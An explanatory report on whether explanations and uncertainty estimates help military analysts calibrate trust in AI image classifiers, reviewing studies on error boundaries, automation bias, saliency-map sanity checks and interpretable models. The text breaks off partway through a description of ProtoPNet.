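# Explanations and uncertainty estimates in military human-AI teams under contested conditions

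## The claim and the military setting it comes from

In a human-AI team, an AI system advises a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces use such teams to sort imagery, spot possible targets and compare courses of action. A team does badly if the person accepts wrong outputs or rejects right ones, and telling right outputs from wrong ones gets harder when the software is unfamiliar and an enemy is interfering with its data. One proposed remedy is to give each output an explanation of why the system produced it and an estimate of how uncertain it is. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) proposed this for military coalitions in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, using an example with an analyst, a camera and camouflaged vehicles.

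### Four vehicles

The analyst is assessing enemy activity across an area of operations. One of the coalition's forward sensors is a camera whose images go to a neural network, a program that developers train on labelled examples instead of writing rules for it. The network identifies the type of each enemy vehicle. For simplicity, the example has two vehicle types and four images, A to D.

A and B show one vehicle of each type, much like the vehicles in the training data, so the network should classify both correctly with little uncertainty.

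The network misclassifies C. It has learned to use camouflage as a cue for vehicle type, and C presumably has a pattern that went with the other type in the training data. When the analyst opens the explanation for this output, it highlights the camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy uses several patterns and that none is specific to one vehicle type, which the people who trained the network may not have known. The analyst therefore treats the label as suspect.

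D wears a pattern that the enemy has only just introduced. The training data contain nothing like it, and the analyst has not heard of it either. In this case the uncertainty estimate helps, because it should be high and give the analyst a reason to distrust the label. An explanation on its own could do harm, because the features the network has learned do not meaningfully represent such an image, and whatever the explanation highlights may mean nothing.

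This is the reason for asking for two aids. The example gives no uncertainty value for C, but that vehicle may have no features that are new to the network, which may well misclassify it with confidence. Catching C therefore takes both an explanation and an analyst who knows how the enemy paints its vehicles. An analyst without that knowledge could look at the same highlighted camouflage and feel reassured. Catching D takes an uncertainty estimate that rises on unfamiliar paint, and the example assumes that it will. Tomsett and colleagues themselves call the scenario "somewhat contrived and overly simplified".

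### The terms

The classifier behind the camera is an AI service, a single piece of AI software with one function. The service may belong to another coalition partner. An AI system consists of one or more such services.

An explanation here means information from an AI system about why it produced a particular output, such as the highlighted camouflage on C, rather than a manual describing how the classifier works in general.

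An uncertainty estimate is an AI system's measure of how likely its output is to be wrong, or of how little information it has about the input. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, as when the camera catches a familiar vehicle from an angle that hides the features separating the two types. More training data would not help there. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more relevant data could reduce. D is the clear example, since labelled photographs of the new camouflage would lower the uncertainty. An analyst who can tell which kind is high knows whether to ask for another look at the vehicle or to doubt the classifier.

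A mental model is a person's working idea of what an AI system can do, how it does it and when it is likely to be wrong. The last part matters most to the analyst and means knowing the error boundary, the line between the inputs that the system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. After C, the analyst has a better mental model because they know that this classifier relies on paint.

Trust calibration means matching one's trust in a system to how well it performs, case by case where possible. Tomsett and colleagues use "trust" narrowly, to mean how much a person believes the outputs are correct or useful for the task at hand. They call this calibration "rapid" because the analyst has to adjust within an operation, vehicle by vehicle, and the stakes of each decision are high. Trust in this sense is a belief, and it can differ from reliance, which is whether the person accepts, checks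 or overrides an output.

### The coalition setting

The argument came out of the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), a research programme that ran from 2016 to 2021. It brought together the US Army Research Laboratory, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and an IBM-led consortium of universities and companies. Staff from both government laboratories co-wrote the 2020 paper. According to DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021), the programme involved about 70 academic and research staff and about 36 doctoral students. It did basic research and produced early demonstrators, but no fielded equipment. Its aims included networks that keep working when links are weak or intermittent, and AI that adapts during an operation and that users can quickly learn to trust to the right degree. A smaller strand studied how hastily assembled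 teams coordinate and how civilian audiences behave.

Conditions are contested when an adversary deceives, jams or damages sensors, networks and data. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the same programme, describes the kind of fight US Army planners had in mind, against an opponent of similar strength on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The allies cannot count on dominance in any of these domains. The opponent tries to split the alliance and to slow the allies in recognising events and making decisions. The allies' sensors have many owners, and in a dense city they might include civilian security cameras. The people reading the results may have no training in information science and may never have used the local equipment.

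Tomsett and colleagues list four difficulties for AI in such an operation, including a shortage of labelled data. A coalition may collect plenty of images, but nobody has the time or staff to clean and label them all for retraining. Another difficulty is drift. The situation changes during the operation, so last month's images no longer represent today's. Adversaries may also manipulate data to confuse the classifier and, through it, the analyst.

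The remaining difficulty is that network links are slow and unreliable. Analysts cannot count on reaching a large central computer, so the coalition spreads its AI services over low-power devices near the front that communicate directly with one another. The services an analyst can reach depend on location, the state of the network and whose task has priority. For example, an analyst may use their own vehicle classifier on Monday and a partner's, trained on that partner's images, on Tuesday.

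Scarce labels, drift and tampering all make distribution shift more likely, meaning that the data the classifier receives differs from the data it was trained on. Nobody can guarantee its performance under those conditions. The weak network also leaves the analyst with an unfamiliar tool, and because coalitions can form quickly, the analyst may have had no chance to train with it. Errors therefore become more common and harder to predict, while the analyst who should catch them has less experience to rely on.

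### From the setting to the two aids

Tomsett and colleagues base their case for explanations on a mismatch between what a model learns to do and what its user needs. The classifier has learned to label images, but the analyst wants to know how dangerous an enemy force is. That depends on what the force's vehicles can do, and vehicles with very different capabilities can look alike. An explanation that shows the visual features behind a label can reveal this mismatch. It may also expose a flaw in the training data that nobody noticed before deployment, as with the camouflage on C.

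The case for uncertainty estimates rests on gaps in the training data. At the start of an operation, the partners deploy models trained on data from earlier operations. Retraining can narrow the gaps later, but only with a small amount of new data, which may be conflicting and of low quality. Some gaps will remain throughout the operation, and the analyst needs to know where they are. The DAIS ITA programme's summary page, *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes interpretable systems as revealing what they know and uncertainty-aware systems as revealing what they do not know.

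That page also claims that the techniques "will allow users to quickly obtain a sufficiently accurate mental model". The research behind it does not support so firm a claim. The 2020 paper is a perspective article, which argues for a position, and it reports no experiment in which analysts, military or otherwise, used the vehicle classifier or any other system. The paper acknowledges that some methods for explaining neural networks had failed basic checks, that there was no settled way to evaluate estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and that research on whether the two aids together improve trust calibration "remains to be done". At the programme's end, DAIS ITA recorded that researchers had tried the uncertainty methods on simulated and academic data and still needed relevant military data sets. The programme did study users of explanations, but the finding it reports is about which kind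 they preferred (for images, examples of similar cases), and people may prefer explanations that do not help them catch errors.

In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* (2025), Marusich, Files and colleagues at the US Army's laboratory quote the 2020 claim. They add that an AI system's reliability can change quickly in a contested environment, so analysts have to keep recalibrating their trust in it. On their reading of earlier studies, people seem to be slow at this, although most of those studies used single systems whose reliability stayed constant.

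They also want finer categories of uncertainty, which would mark information as corrupt, incomplete or inconsistent, for example, and name the source responsible. This looks useful for the analyst, who would respond differently to a damaged camera than to a new camouflage pattern. But researchers define the existing categories differently. Marusich and colleagues sort uncertainty by whether it comes from the model (epistemic) or the data (aleatoric), while Tomsett and colleagues sort it by whether more data would reduce it. A noisy image from a jammed sensor is aleatoric under the first definition, but Tomsett and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a noisy image as an example of high epistemic uncertainty, because it looks unlike the training images. Such images are a central case in contested conditions, so anyone comparing studies has to check which definition each one uses.

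The 2025 text is a position paper, so it adds no experiment either. It is the more cautious of the two. According to the paper, it "might be too soon to judge" whether communicating uncertainty is enough to produce calibrated trust or appropriate reliance.

### The argument in six premises

The following list reconstructs what has to be true for Tomsett and colleagues' argument to work. The division into steps and the wording are this report's.

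1. A human-AI team does better than its members only if the human knows when the AI is likely to err.
2. In a coalition operation, people have little chance to learn this through training or use.
3. Explanations show what the system has learned.
4. Uncertainty estimates show what the system has not learned.
5. Both aids stay informative when data, tasks, sensors and networks change.
6. People under pressure can use both aids.

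If all six hold, there is a strong case for building both aids into any AI service that a coalition partner may have to use.

Premise 1 is less secure than it looks. The 2020 paper cites two works for the claim that teams can beat their members, and one of them is about pathologists looking for breast cancer in lymph nodes, a task with no adversary. A team might also get some of the benefit without any mental model. DAIS ITA reports that accuracy rose when researchers withheld decisions on highly uncertain test data. An analyst could easily follow a rule of that kind ("above this level of uncertainty, ignore the label"). The rule would deal with D if the uncertainty estimate is reasonably good, but it would not help with C if the network is confident there.

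The military case depends mostly on premise 5. Explanations and uncertainty estimates usually come from the same network that produces the label, working on the same image, so whatever damages the label may damage them too. In the vehicle example, the explanation for D may be meaningless, and the analyst needs the uncertainty estimate to know that. But the analyst has no similar check on the estimate itself. If the estimated uncertainty stays low on D, the analyst gets a wrong label, an apparently sensible explanation and no warning, which is arguably worse than getting the label alone.

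Premise 6 could fail even with perfect software. The 2020 paper itself points out that people reason poorly with probabilities and that explanations can make them too trusting. It leaves open which presentation would suit which user. The premise is also much more likely to hold for an analyst with one vehicle on the screen and ten minutes to spare than for one with forty vehicles.

The question has become practical because over 100,000 people were using Palantir's Maven Smart System by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Maven uses AI to pick out potential targets, such as enemy vehicles, from satellite, drone and radar data (Newsmax, 2026, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, a Reuters story). Language models are now part of this work too. The Newsmax story, from March, described Maven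 as using Anthropic's Claude, despite a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In August the Pentagon launched a military version of ChatGPT for work with controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*).

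## Mental models of where an AI system errs

Premise 1 is that a human-AI team does better than either member alone only if the human knows when the AI is likely to err. The following example shows how much that knowledge can help. Suppose the analyst has to identify 1,000 vehicles with the classifier's help, and 100 of them wear a confusing camouflage. The classifier is right on 95% of the 900 ordinary vehicles but only 40% of the camouflaged ones. The analyst alone is right on 80% of each group.

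| What the analyst does | Ordinary vehicles right (of 900) | Camouflaged vehicles right (of 100) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every vehicle alone | 720 | 80 | 80.0% |
| Accepts every AI label | 855 | 40 | 89.5% |
| Judges only the camouflaged vehicles | 855 | 80 | 93.5% |
| Judges 100 ordinary vehicles, accepts the AI label on the rest | 840 | 40 | 88.0% |

Accepting every label beats the analyst's own judgement, and an analyst who knows about the camouflage gains another four percentage points. In the last row, the analyst is wrong about the classifier's weakness. They distrust the labels on 100 ordinary vehicles, perhaps because of some mud, and accept those on the camouflaged ones. The team then does worse than if the analyst had accepted every label.

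Taking over a camouflaged vehicle gains 0.4 correct labels on average, while taking over an ordinary one loses 0.15. An analyst who judges all 100 camouflaged vehicles could therefore also take over up to 266 ordinary ones and still have a net gain. So a rough mental model can be good enough if it covers the camouflaged vehicles. The gain also depends on the analyst being better than the classifier on those vehicles. If the camouflage fooled both equally, knowing about it would not increase the number of correct labels, although the analyst could still ask for another look.

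A 2024 meta-analysis, summarised in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, particularly in decision tasks. We would expect this result from premise 1 if people usually don't know where the AI errs, but an average across many experiments cannot show that this lack of knowledge was the cause.

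### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish the error boundary, which separates right labels from wrong ones, from the classifier's decision boundary, which separates one vehicle type from the other. They treat a person's mental model as the person's own version of the error boundary, a guess for each vehicle about whether its label is right. The person may base that guess on information the AI lacks. A doctor may know that a patient skips their medication even if the records don't show it, just as the analyst knows how the enemy paints its vehicles.

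An analyst who knows that the classifier fails on a certain camouflage may still trust it overall, and may accept its label on a camouflaged vehicle because thirty more labels are waiting to be checked. A mental model of the classifier also differs from situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. The analyst may know exactly where the classifier errs and still not notice that the vehicles are heading for a bridge.

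Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can learn an error boundary from experience. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check objects on a simulated assembly line for defects. A simulated AI named Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not get better at spotting defects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

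On average, the workers learned. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and worked out that colour was irrelevant only after another costly mistake. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

How well people learned where Marvin erred depended on the pattern of its errors. Teams scored higher when the errors followed one combination of features (red squares, for example) than when they followed two (red squares or small circles). Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased, because people had more possible patterns to consider.

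The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In some conditions, Marvin erred on 70%, 85% or all of the objects that fitted the pattern and on no others. The share of workers making the best choice rose over time in these conditions and approached 100%. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, the share stayed close to half. The payoffs may explain some of this difference. With a 15% error rate, accepting a recommendation earned 1 cent on average instead of 4, so workers had little reason to accept even when it was the better choice.

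The 1,000 vehicles resemble that difficult condition. The classifier is wrong on 60% of the camouflaged vehicles and 5% of the others, so the analyst will see it succeed on some camouflaged vehicles and fail on some uncamouflaged ones. The analyst is also worse off than the workers because they found out after every decision whether it was right, while an analyst may never learn what a vehicle really was. The workers' button always gave the correct answer, but the analyst's own judgement can be wrong. An update to the classifier can also move the boundary after the analyst has learned it.

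The experiment had only 25 workers in each condition. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which probably makes people look better at learning than they are. According to *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. The 2019 result supports the idea that people can learn simple, consistent errors with enough feedback, but it gives much less reason to think that an analyst would learn the classifier's errors during an operation.

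### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias, or over-reliance, means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. An analyst over-relies by accepting wrong labels on camouflaged vehicles, or by overlooking a vehicle because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion, or under-reliance, means rejecting a system's output in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the system is more reliable, as when the analyst overrides labels on ordinary vehicles.

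Trusting a system too much and trusting it too little can both kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot air-defence missile, in which three people died. Automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification had failed, and established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an example of the opposite error, in which the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

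Horowitz and Kahn studied both tendencies in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

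People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25% among those with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginner's overconfidence, in which people know enough about AI to rely on it but too little to see its limits.

That interpretation is plausible, but these figures do not establish it. They count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they don't show who switched at the right moments. The upper end of the scale also has few participants, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

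Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They separated wrong switches from right ones using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The civilians followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to distorted judgement. They suggest military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

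A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task, and people who can do a task themselves have less reason to change their answers, whatever they know about AI. In the practice rounds, before any advice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the behaviour would be sensible in an actual operation. But the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random, so the description could not help cadets identify the wrong advice, and their response to it does not show that they knew where the AI erred.

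The cadets' skill at the task points to a problem with premise 1, because knowing one's own limits can partly replace knowing the AI's. Suppose the analyst gets 80% right by recognising 600 vehicles with certainty and guessing between the two types on the other 400. The analyst keeps their own answer on the 600 and accepts the classifier's label on the 400. If the uncertain vehicles are a fair sample of both groups, and the classifier does no worse on them than usual, the team is right on 95.8% of the vehicles. That is higher than the 93.5% in the table, even though the analyst doesn't know that the classifier is less accurate on camouflaged vehicles. Knowing this as well would add only 0.4 percentage points.

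People are rarely that confident and that accurate, and an enemy's deception may fool the analyst and the classifier about the same vehicles. Still, the "only if" in premise 1 is too strong, because knowing when the AI errs is just one way for a team to outperform any of its members alone. This knowledge matters most when people are poor judges of their own answers.

A very accurate system may make over-reliance worse. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has just seen a system label many ordinary vehicles correctly is badly prepared for it to mislabel a camouflaged one.

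### How to measure a mental model

One way to measure people's mental models of an AI is to have them predict when it will be right and pay them for accuracy. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han et al., 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which participants predicted an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions. Such a prediction can be accurate but of little use to the analyst, because someone who knows that the classifier is right on 89.5% of vehicles, but not which ones, has no basis for choosing what to override. A better test would have people predict whether the classifier is right on individual vehicles.

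Han and colleagues studied machine translation of speech. Users formed better mental models with practice, especially if they knew some of the source language, but mainly by noticing surface signs of error. Vehicle labels may offer fewer such signs, since a wrong label looks the same as a right one.

Another approach is to ask people to describe how the AI behaves. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* reports a large online study in which people played a game with an AI agent and then answered a survey about it. People who won more often also estimated the agent's abilities better. A good mental model may help people win, or winners may have had more chance to see what the agent could do. The paper also argues that understanding the underlying technology is not enough and that people have to study the system's behaviour. A course on neural networks,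 for example, would not teach the analyst that this classifier relies on paint. Descriptions are also an imperfect measure, since people can state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it under pressure.

Researchers can also infer people's mental models from reliance, by recording which outputs they accept and which they override. This worked well in Bansal and colleagues' game because the workers had no skill of their own at the task. Elsewhere, reliance also depends on workload, the stakes and people's confidence in themselves. An analyst who accepts a label on a camouflaged vehicle may not know that the system errs on such vehicles, or may know but have no time to check. It seems best to also ask people to predict, case by case, whether the system will be right, since this would distinguish the two explanations.

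### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Trust questionnaires are cheaper than any of these, and researchers use them widely. But several studies suggest that the answers are only weakly related to how people use a system or how well they perform with it.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a simulator study of 17 US Army aviators. In trials of about five minutes, the aviators managed four tasks at once, such as tracking a target and handling communications. They could hand any task over to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Before the trials, they filled in a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in another about their trust in this system. Neither set of answers predicted how much they used the automation.

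The aviators' workload and the type of task were better predictors of whether they used the automation. They were more likely to accept a prompt to turn it on when their workload was high, and more likely to turn it on unprompted for tasks that needed continuous attention. They used the 70% and 90% versions about equally, perhaps because both seemed good enough. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, and the researchers say the results may not hold for very unreliable automation. But if military pilots with an average of about 2,200 flight hours don't adjust their use to a 20-point difference in reliability, it would be unwise to assume that an analyst will.

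An older experiment is closer to the analyst's task. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 civilians (students and online workers) to find tanks in computer-generated grassland. The study was for the US Army, and the displays imitated augmented reality, which overlays digital markings on what a soldier sees. Icons marked the tanks with a reliability between 25% and 100%. Half the participants saw errors in which tanks had no icons, and the other half saw the same number of errors in which icons appeared on houses.

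People whose system put false icons on houses missed tanks more than four times as often as people whose system left tanks unmarked, even though every tank they were looking for had an icon. They were also twice as likely to mark something that was not a tank. As false icons became more common, they spent less time searching each scene, while people with missing icons spent more. The two groups gave similar trust ratings, so a developer who looked only at the questionnaires would have concluded that the two systems were about equally good.

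Soldiers in combat would be more motivated than students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. The point about measurement doesn't depend on that size, and the West Point study gives it some support. The cadets and civilians had similar average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations and the civilians after 23%.

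### Telling users about limits in advance

Analysts who have little time to learn from experience could instead be told about the system's limits before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI) with 418 adults in the UK, who rated an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. Each of the 15 cases came with a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the image regions that influenced it. One group saw no examples beforehand. Other groups saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. The group warned about the system's limits saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot.

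The warning did not make people more sceptical. Those who received it had also seen examples, and they gave an average trust rating of 0.731 per case on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.668 for the group without examples. But their trust did not differ significantly from that of the other groups who had seen examples, so it isn't clear that the warning itself had any effect.

The cases participants saw mattered more than the introduction they received beforehand for how closely their trust matched the AI's performance. Each participant received one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in this match. The introduction explained about another 3%. This difference is less striking than it looks because the AI did better on some sets than on others. Someone who rated everything at 0.7 would have seemed well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another.

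Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This may be because they never saw the correct diagnoses, whereas the assembly-line workers found out after each choice whether it was right. Like the people judging skin lesions, the analyst may well never learn the correct answers. Ventura and colleagues also measured only ratings, so their results do not show whether a warning would change which outputs people accept.

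The real problem may be that people were warned the system could be fragile, but not told which of the 15 predictions to doubt. The descriptions in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment were just as general, and people changed their answers less than two percentage points more often when the AI was described as having "extensive" testing than when it was described as still in testing. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes more specific descriptions, with developers testing the system on particular groups of cases and telling users how it performs on each. The analyst might then learn in a briefing that the classifier is right on only 40% of vehicles with a certain camouflage. An analyst who remembered and acted on this would get the full 93.5%, starting with the first vehicle.

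A briefing like this seems the easiest way to provide a mental model, and coalition partners should probably supply one wherever they can. But it can cover only known weaknesses. It would have covered C only if developers had tested the classifier on vehicles whose paint did not match their type. It could not have covered D, because nobody had seen that camouflage before.

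## What explanations can reveal about an AI system

Premise 3 is that explanations show what the system has learned. Vehicle C is a good test, because the classifier mislabels it for a reason that an explanation could expose. Suppose that the two vehicle types are tanks and trucks, that the tanks in the training data wore striped camouflage, and that C is a striped truck that the classifier labels as a tank. The truck is too far from the camera for the analyst to identify it unaided. Five common kinds of explanation might look like this:

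| Kind of explanation | What the analyst might see for C | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Bright colour over the truck's striped side | Whether the stripes mattered or the shape beneath them |
| Similar training examples | Three training photos of striped tanks | Which of the features they share with C mattered |
| Contrast | "With plain paint, the label would have been truck" | Whether other changes would also have flipped the label |
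| Rule | "If striped and longer than six metres, then tank" | Whether the classifier really follows this rule |
| Written reason | "Tank, because of the low hull and striped paint" | Whether this is the real reason or only a plausible one |

The heat map is harder to interpret than Tomsett and colleagues suggest. In their example, it highlights the camouflage and the analyst draws the right conclusion. But because camouflage covers the vehicle, the heat map would look much the same if the classifier relied on the shape of the hull. The analyst could easily take either map as a sign that the classifier was using the right part of the image.

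The contrast is the most useful of the five for C because it identifies the paint as the cause, but it is also hard to produce. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe two obstacles they met in a programme on explainable AI funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. First, people want contrasts in terms such as clothing or paint, but an image classifier receives pixels, and experiments on pixels can give misleading answers about paint. Second, many different changes would usually have flipped an output, and nobody has a general method for choosing which to show. Repainting C, shortening it or photographing it from the front might each have produced the label "truck", but only learning about the repainting would alert the analyst.

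An explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually produced the output, and the analyst has to understand it well enough to act on it. A list of every multiplication inside the network would be faithful but useless to the analyst. The explanation "Tank, because it has tracks" is easy to understand but false for C.

### How a heat map works

Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for visual patterns in many successive layers. For C, it would go through these steps:

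1. The network processes the image. Its last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, with 14 by 14 cells in some common networks. Each grid has high values where one particular pattern appears, such as stripes or wheels.
2. Grad-CAM takes the network's score for one label, here "tank", and calculates how much that score would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient.
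3. It averages the gradients across each grid, which gives every grid a single weight. A positive weight means that the pattern counts towards "tank".
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces any negative totals with zero.
5. It stretches the result to the size of the photograph and lays it over the image as colour.

The heat map for label $c$ is $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$, where $A^k$ is a feature map, $\alpha_k^c$ is its weight and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

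Suppose the grid for stripes has a weight of 0.6 and the grid for wheels -0.3. A cell on the truck's side has a stripe value of 5 and a wheel value of 0, so its total is 3.0 and it appears bright. A cell over the wheels has a stripe value of 1 and a wheel value of 4, so its total is -0.6, which becomes zero. The analyst sees a bright side and nothing over the wheels, even though the wheels counted against "tank". To see them, the analyst would need a second map, for "truck".

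Asking for both maps is generally a good habit. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct label. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", made from the same photo of a dog, look essentially alike. Selvaraju and colleagues show Grad-CAM separating a cat from a dog in one photo, but the animals are in different places. "Tank" and "truck" are competing labels for one object, so their maps may well overlap.

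Grad-CAM's grid is also too coarse to separate paint from the metal underneath. To show finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, an older method that highlights individual pixels. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the stripes on a tiger cat and seems to be the version the analyst needs for C.

### Whether heat maps depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these heat maps, also called saliency maps, depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and remade the map after each layer. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could memorise without learning anything useful for new images. They then compared its maps with those of a properly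 trained network. A map that shows what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

Grad-CAM and a simple map of the gradients passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the first test their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. Two other methods gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the values that separate evidence for a label from evidence against it no longer matched the original map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) cites a similar example, in which most methods produced very similar-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels.

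The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using any classifier. Striped camouflage like C's is full of sharp edges, so such a map would highlight the stripes on any striped vehicle, whatever the classifier relied on. The analyst would be right to distrust the label on C, but only by luck, and would distrust correct labels on striped tanks for the same reason. The version of Grad-CAM fine enough to show stripes failed the test, and the version that passed may be too coarse to show them.

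Passing shows only that a map depends on the model. The map can still highlight the wrong parts of the image. Some researchers have proposed metrics to score how faithful a map is. Tomsett and Preece, who both worked on the 2020 coalition paper, examined such metrics with colleagues in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They found the metrics unreliable for the network they tested and advised developers not to depend on any single one.

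*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also challenges the 2018 results, reporting that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed the test and highlighted the right object. The 2018 failures may therefore be weaker evidence against the methods than they first seemed. A more basic problem, which the paper also acknowledges, is that researchers generally do not know what the correct map looks like.

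*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 test to the maps from a newer type of image classifier and reports that they changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. This result gives the same limited reassurance about these maps as the 2018 result gave about Grad-CAM.

A more direct check for the analyst's purposes would follow the 2021 design. Developers could train one classifier on images where only the paint determines the label and another on images where only the shape does, then test whether analysts can tell from the heat maps which classifier is which. If they can't, the maps would not help with C, even if they score well on other tests.

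### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using such classifiers for high-stakes decisions. She distinguishes explaining a black box, which is a model too complicated or secret for people to follow, from building a model that people can follow.

Her main objection is that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. Even an explanation that matches every output can use different features from the model. Suppose every tank in the training data has both stripes and tracks. "Striped means tank" and "tracks mean tank" would then predict the classifier's labels on that data equally well, and only an unusual vehicle like C would show which rule describes the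 classifier.

Rudin also disputes that accuracy requires opaque models. Her best-known example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules based only on age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. She argues that this should happen often, because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and the larger and more varied that group of models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can understand. The vehicle data fit this argument. A model that uses tracks and one that uses stripes would do equally well in training, but developers who could read both models would know which to deploy.

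*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to the paper, this rule would probably keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions almost entirely.

Tomsett and colleagues reply that the rule would exclude neural networks from the work coalitions need them for. Each column in the COMPAS data already has a clear meaning, such as age. A photograph is a grid of pixels, and nobody knows how to specify by hand which combinations of pixels make a tank. The same is true of audio, video and ordinary language. Neural networks do well on such data because they learn the useful features themselves.

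Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, but she thinks developers can build some interpretability into the networks. She helped develop the example that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, present, a network called ProtoPNet that classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary convolutional network divides the image into a grid of patches (7 by 7 for bird photos) and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
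2. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes for each class, ten in the bird experiments. Each prototype is the description of an actual patch from a training image, so people can look at it.
3. For a new image, the network measures the distance $d$ between each prototype and each patch. It converts the distance into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and keeps the best match for each prototype.
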